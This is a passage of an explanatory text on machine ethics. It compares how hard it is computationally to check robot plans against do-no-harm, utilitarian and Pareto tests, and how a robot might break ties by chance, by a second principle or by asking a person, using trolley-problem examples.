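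In the corollary's construction, the plan of doing a1 alone leads either to a state at least as good as every reachable state in every respect, or to one that some reachable state dominates. The lower bound therefore also applies to any other test that permits the plan in the first case and forbids it in the second, including priority tests and tests with a range of weights. The difficulty comes from having to know what else the robot could have done, not from adding up utilities.

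| Test for plans | What a program must examine | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | Each action in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | The plan with any of its actions left out | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian test | Every reachable state | PSPACE-complete |
| Pareto test | Every reachable state | PSPACE-complete |

(A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. For do-no-harm, the proof is a list of actions that the robot could have left out to avoid a harm.)

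The rule about actions is fast because somebody has already decided which actions are bad. It doesn't compare a plan with the alternatives, so it would permit a plan that left the five people on the track to die.

Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, note that an earlier analysis found that judging by consequences and judging by duties both require exponential time in the worst case, and they describe the results as conflicting. The results for utilitarianism need not conflict, since a program can solve any problem in PSPACE in exponential time. The results for duties do conflict, perhaps because the two analyses formalise duties differently.

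Stenseke and Balkenius also ran a simulation with ten situations, in which each action had a random value from −40 to +40. One program always searched for the best action. Another took the first action it found to have a positive value, which was faster but gave worse results. A third found the best action in each situation once, stored it as a rule and followed the rule afterwards. It did as well as the full search with about a twentieth of the computing steps. But the options in each situation never changed, and a stored rule to choose Y over X would be out of date as soon as Z became available.

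Neither test is slow when the robot already has a short list of options. With 100 options and 20 relevant facts, the utilitarian test takes about 2,000 additions. The Pareto test takes at most 9,900 comparisons between options, each covering 20 facts.

### Searching for a plan that passes

Krarup and colleagues describe an algorithm that looks for a plan that passes the utilitarian test. It goes through the possible states from highest total utility to lowest, uses an ordinary planning program to check whether the robot can reach each one, and stops at the first that it can. If that state satisfies the robot's original goal, the plan for reaching it is permissible. Otherwise the algorithm reports that no permissible plan for the goal exists.

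In this version of the trolley case, the only goal is that the man at the lever has made his decision. The algorithm first tries the states in which nobody dies, which have a total utility of 5 + 1 = 6, but the planner can't reach them. It then tries the states in which the one dies and the five live, which have a total utility of 5 − 1 = 4. The planner can reach one of these by pulling the lever, so the algorithm returns that plan.

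When several states have the same total, the algorithm first tries those that satisfy the original goal. Suppose the robot can reach two states that tie for the highest total, and only one of them satisfies the goal. If the algorithm tried the other one first, it would wrongly report that no permissible plan existed.

The search is guaranteed to finish but may take a very long time. Twenty facts allow 1,048,576 states, and each may require a separate run of the planner. A similar search could work for the Pareto test. The robot would start with any plan, use the planner to find a reachable state that dominates the plan's result, and repeat this until none was left. Each new state dominates all the earlier ones, so the search can't return to a previous state. The final state may depend on the starting plan, however, and the search would have to keep the goal fixed if the robot was still supposed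 to achieve it.

### Choosing by chance, by a second principle or by asking

Picking at random is the quickest way to choose among options that pass. When the options are two equally urgent rescues, a coin toss also gives both people the same chance of being rescued. Noise often broke the tie in Winfield's experiment, but noise is not necessarily fair. If A's sensors had detected robots on its left slightly sooner, A would have kept saving those.

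The robot must toss the coin once and keep to the result. Suppose it starts with Z and tosses a fair coin at each chance to switch, first to X and then from X to Y. It stays with Z half the time but ends up with Y a quarter of the time. In the Monday and Tuesday example, a separate toss each day also gives a one-in-four chance of (1, 1). Tossing a coin between the plans that pass would avoid both Y and (1, 1).

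A second principle gives the robot a reason for its choice, but not every principle can break a tie. If two options tie for the greatest total utility, neither can dominate the other, so the Pareto test can never break a utilitarian tie. Leximin can break a tie between (5, 5) and (9, 1), which both total 10. It selects (5, 5) because the worst-off person does better.

Choosing the option with the greatest total among those that pass the Pareto test gives the same result as using the utilitarian test alone. It therefore requires comparing Ann's gains with Ben's, which a designer may have chosen the Pareto test to avoid. The robot could instead continue with its current option unless another dominates it. This rule needs no such comparison and prevents dithering, but it favours whoever the robot helped first.

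Asking a person brings in information that the model may lack. It may also matter who chooses. Sen notes that people's preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. A family might accept a decision from a relative that they would resent from a machine, even if the outcome were the same.

To answer well, the person needs to know the alternatives. The system built by Krarup and colleagues lets users ask questions such as "Why did you refrain from pulling the lever, rather than pulling it?" It constructs the alternative plan, evaluates it under a chosen principle and explains the result. In their example, a railway conductor rejects the answer based on the do-no-harm principle, asks again under the utilitarian principle and decides to pull the lever.

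An online study tested the explanations, with 245 participants in the final analysis. Each participant read a robot's judgement of the trolley case with an explanation, then predicted its judgement of the footbridge case. Those who read a utilitarian explanation were more likely than those who read one based on duty or avoiding harm to expect the robot to permit pushing the man. Adding a description of the alternative made no significant difference. The explanations seem to help people understand a robot's principle, but the study did not test whether they help people make better decisions.

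Asking can also go wrong if the robot asks different people at different times. While bringing Ben his hot dinner, the robot could ask Ann whether to help her instead, and she would say yes. It could then ask Ben whether to come back with the cold dinner, and he would say yes too. Both answers would be sensible, but the robot would have gone from Z to X to Y. It should instead show them all the options it knows of at the start and record the answer.

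Often there is no time for this. In one of the runs where A saved neither robot, it detected both dangers after 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance. For choices that quick, people would have to agree in advance on how the robot should choose.
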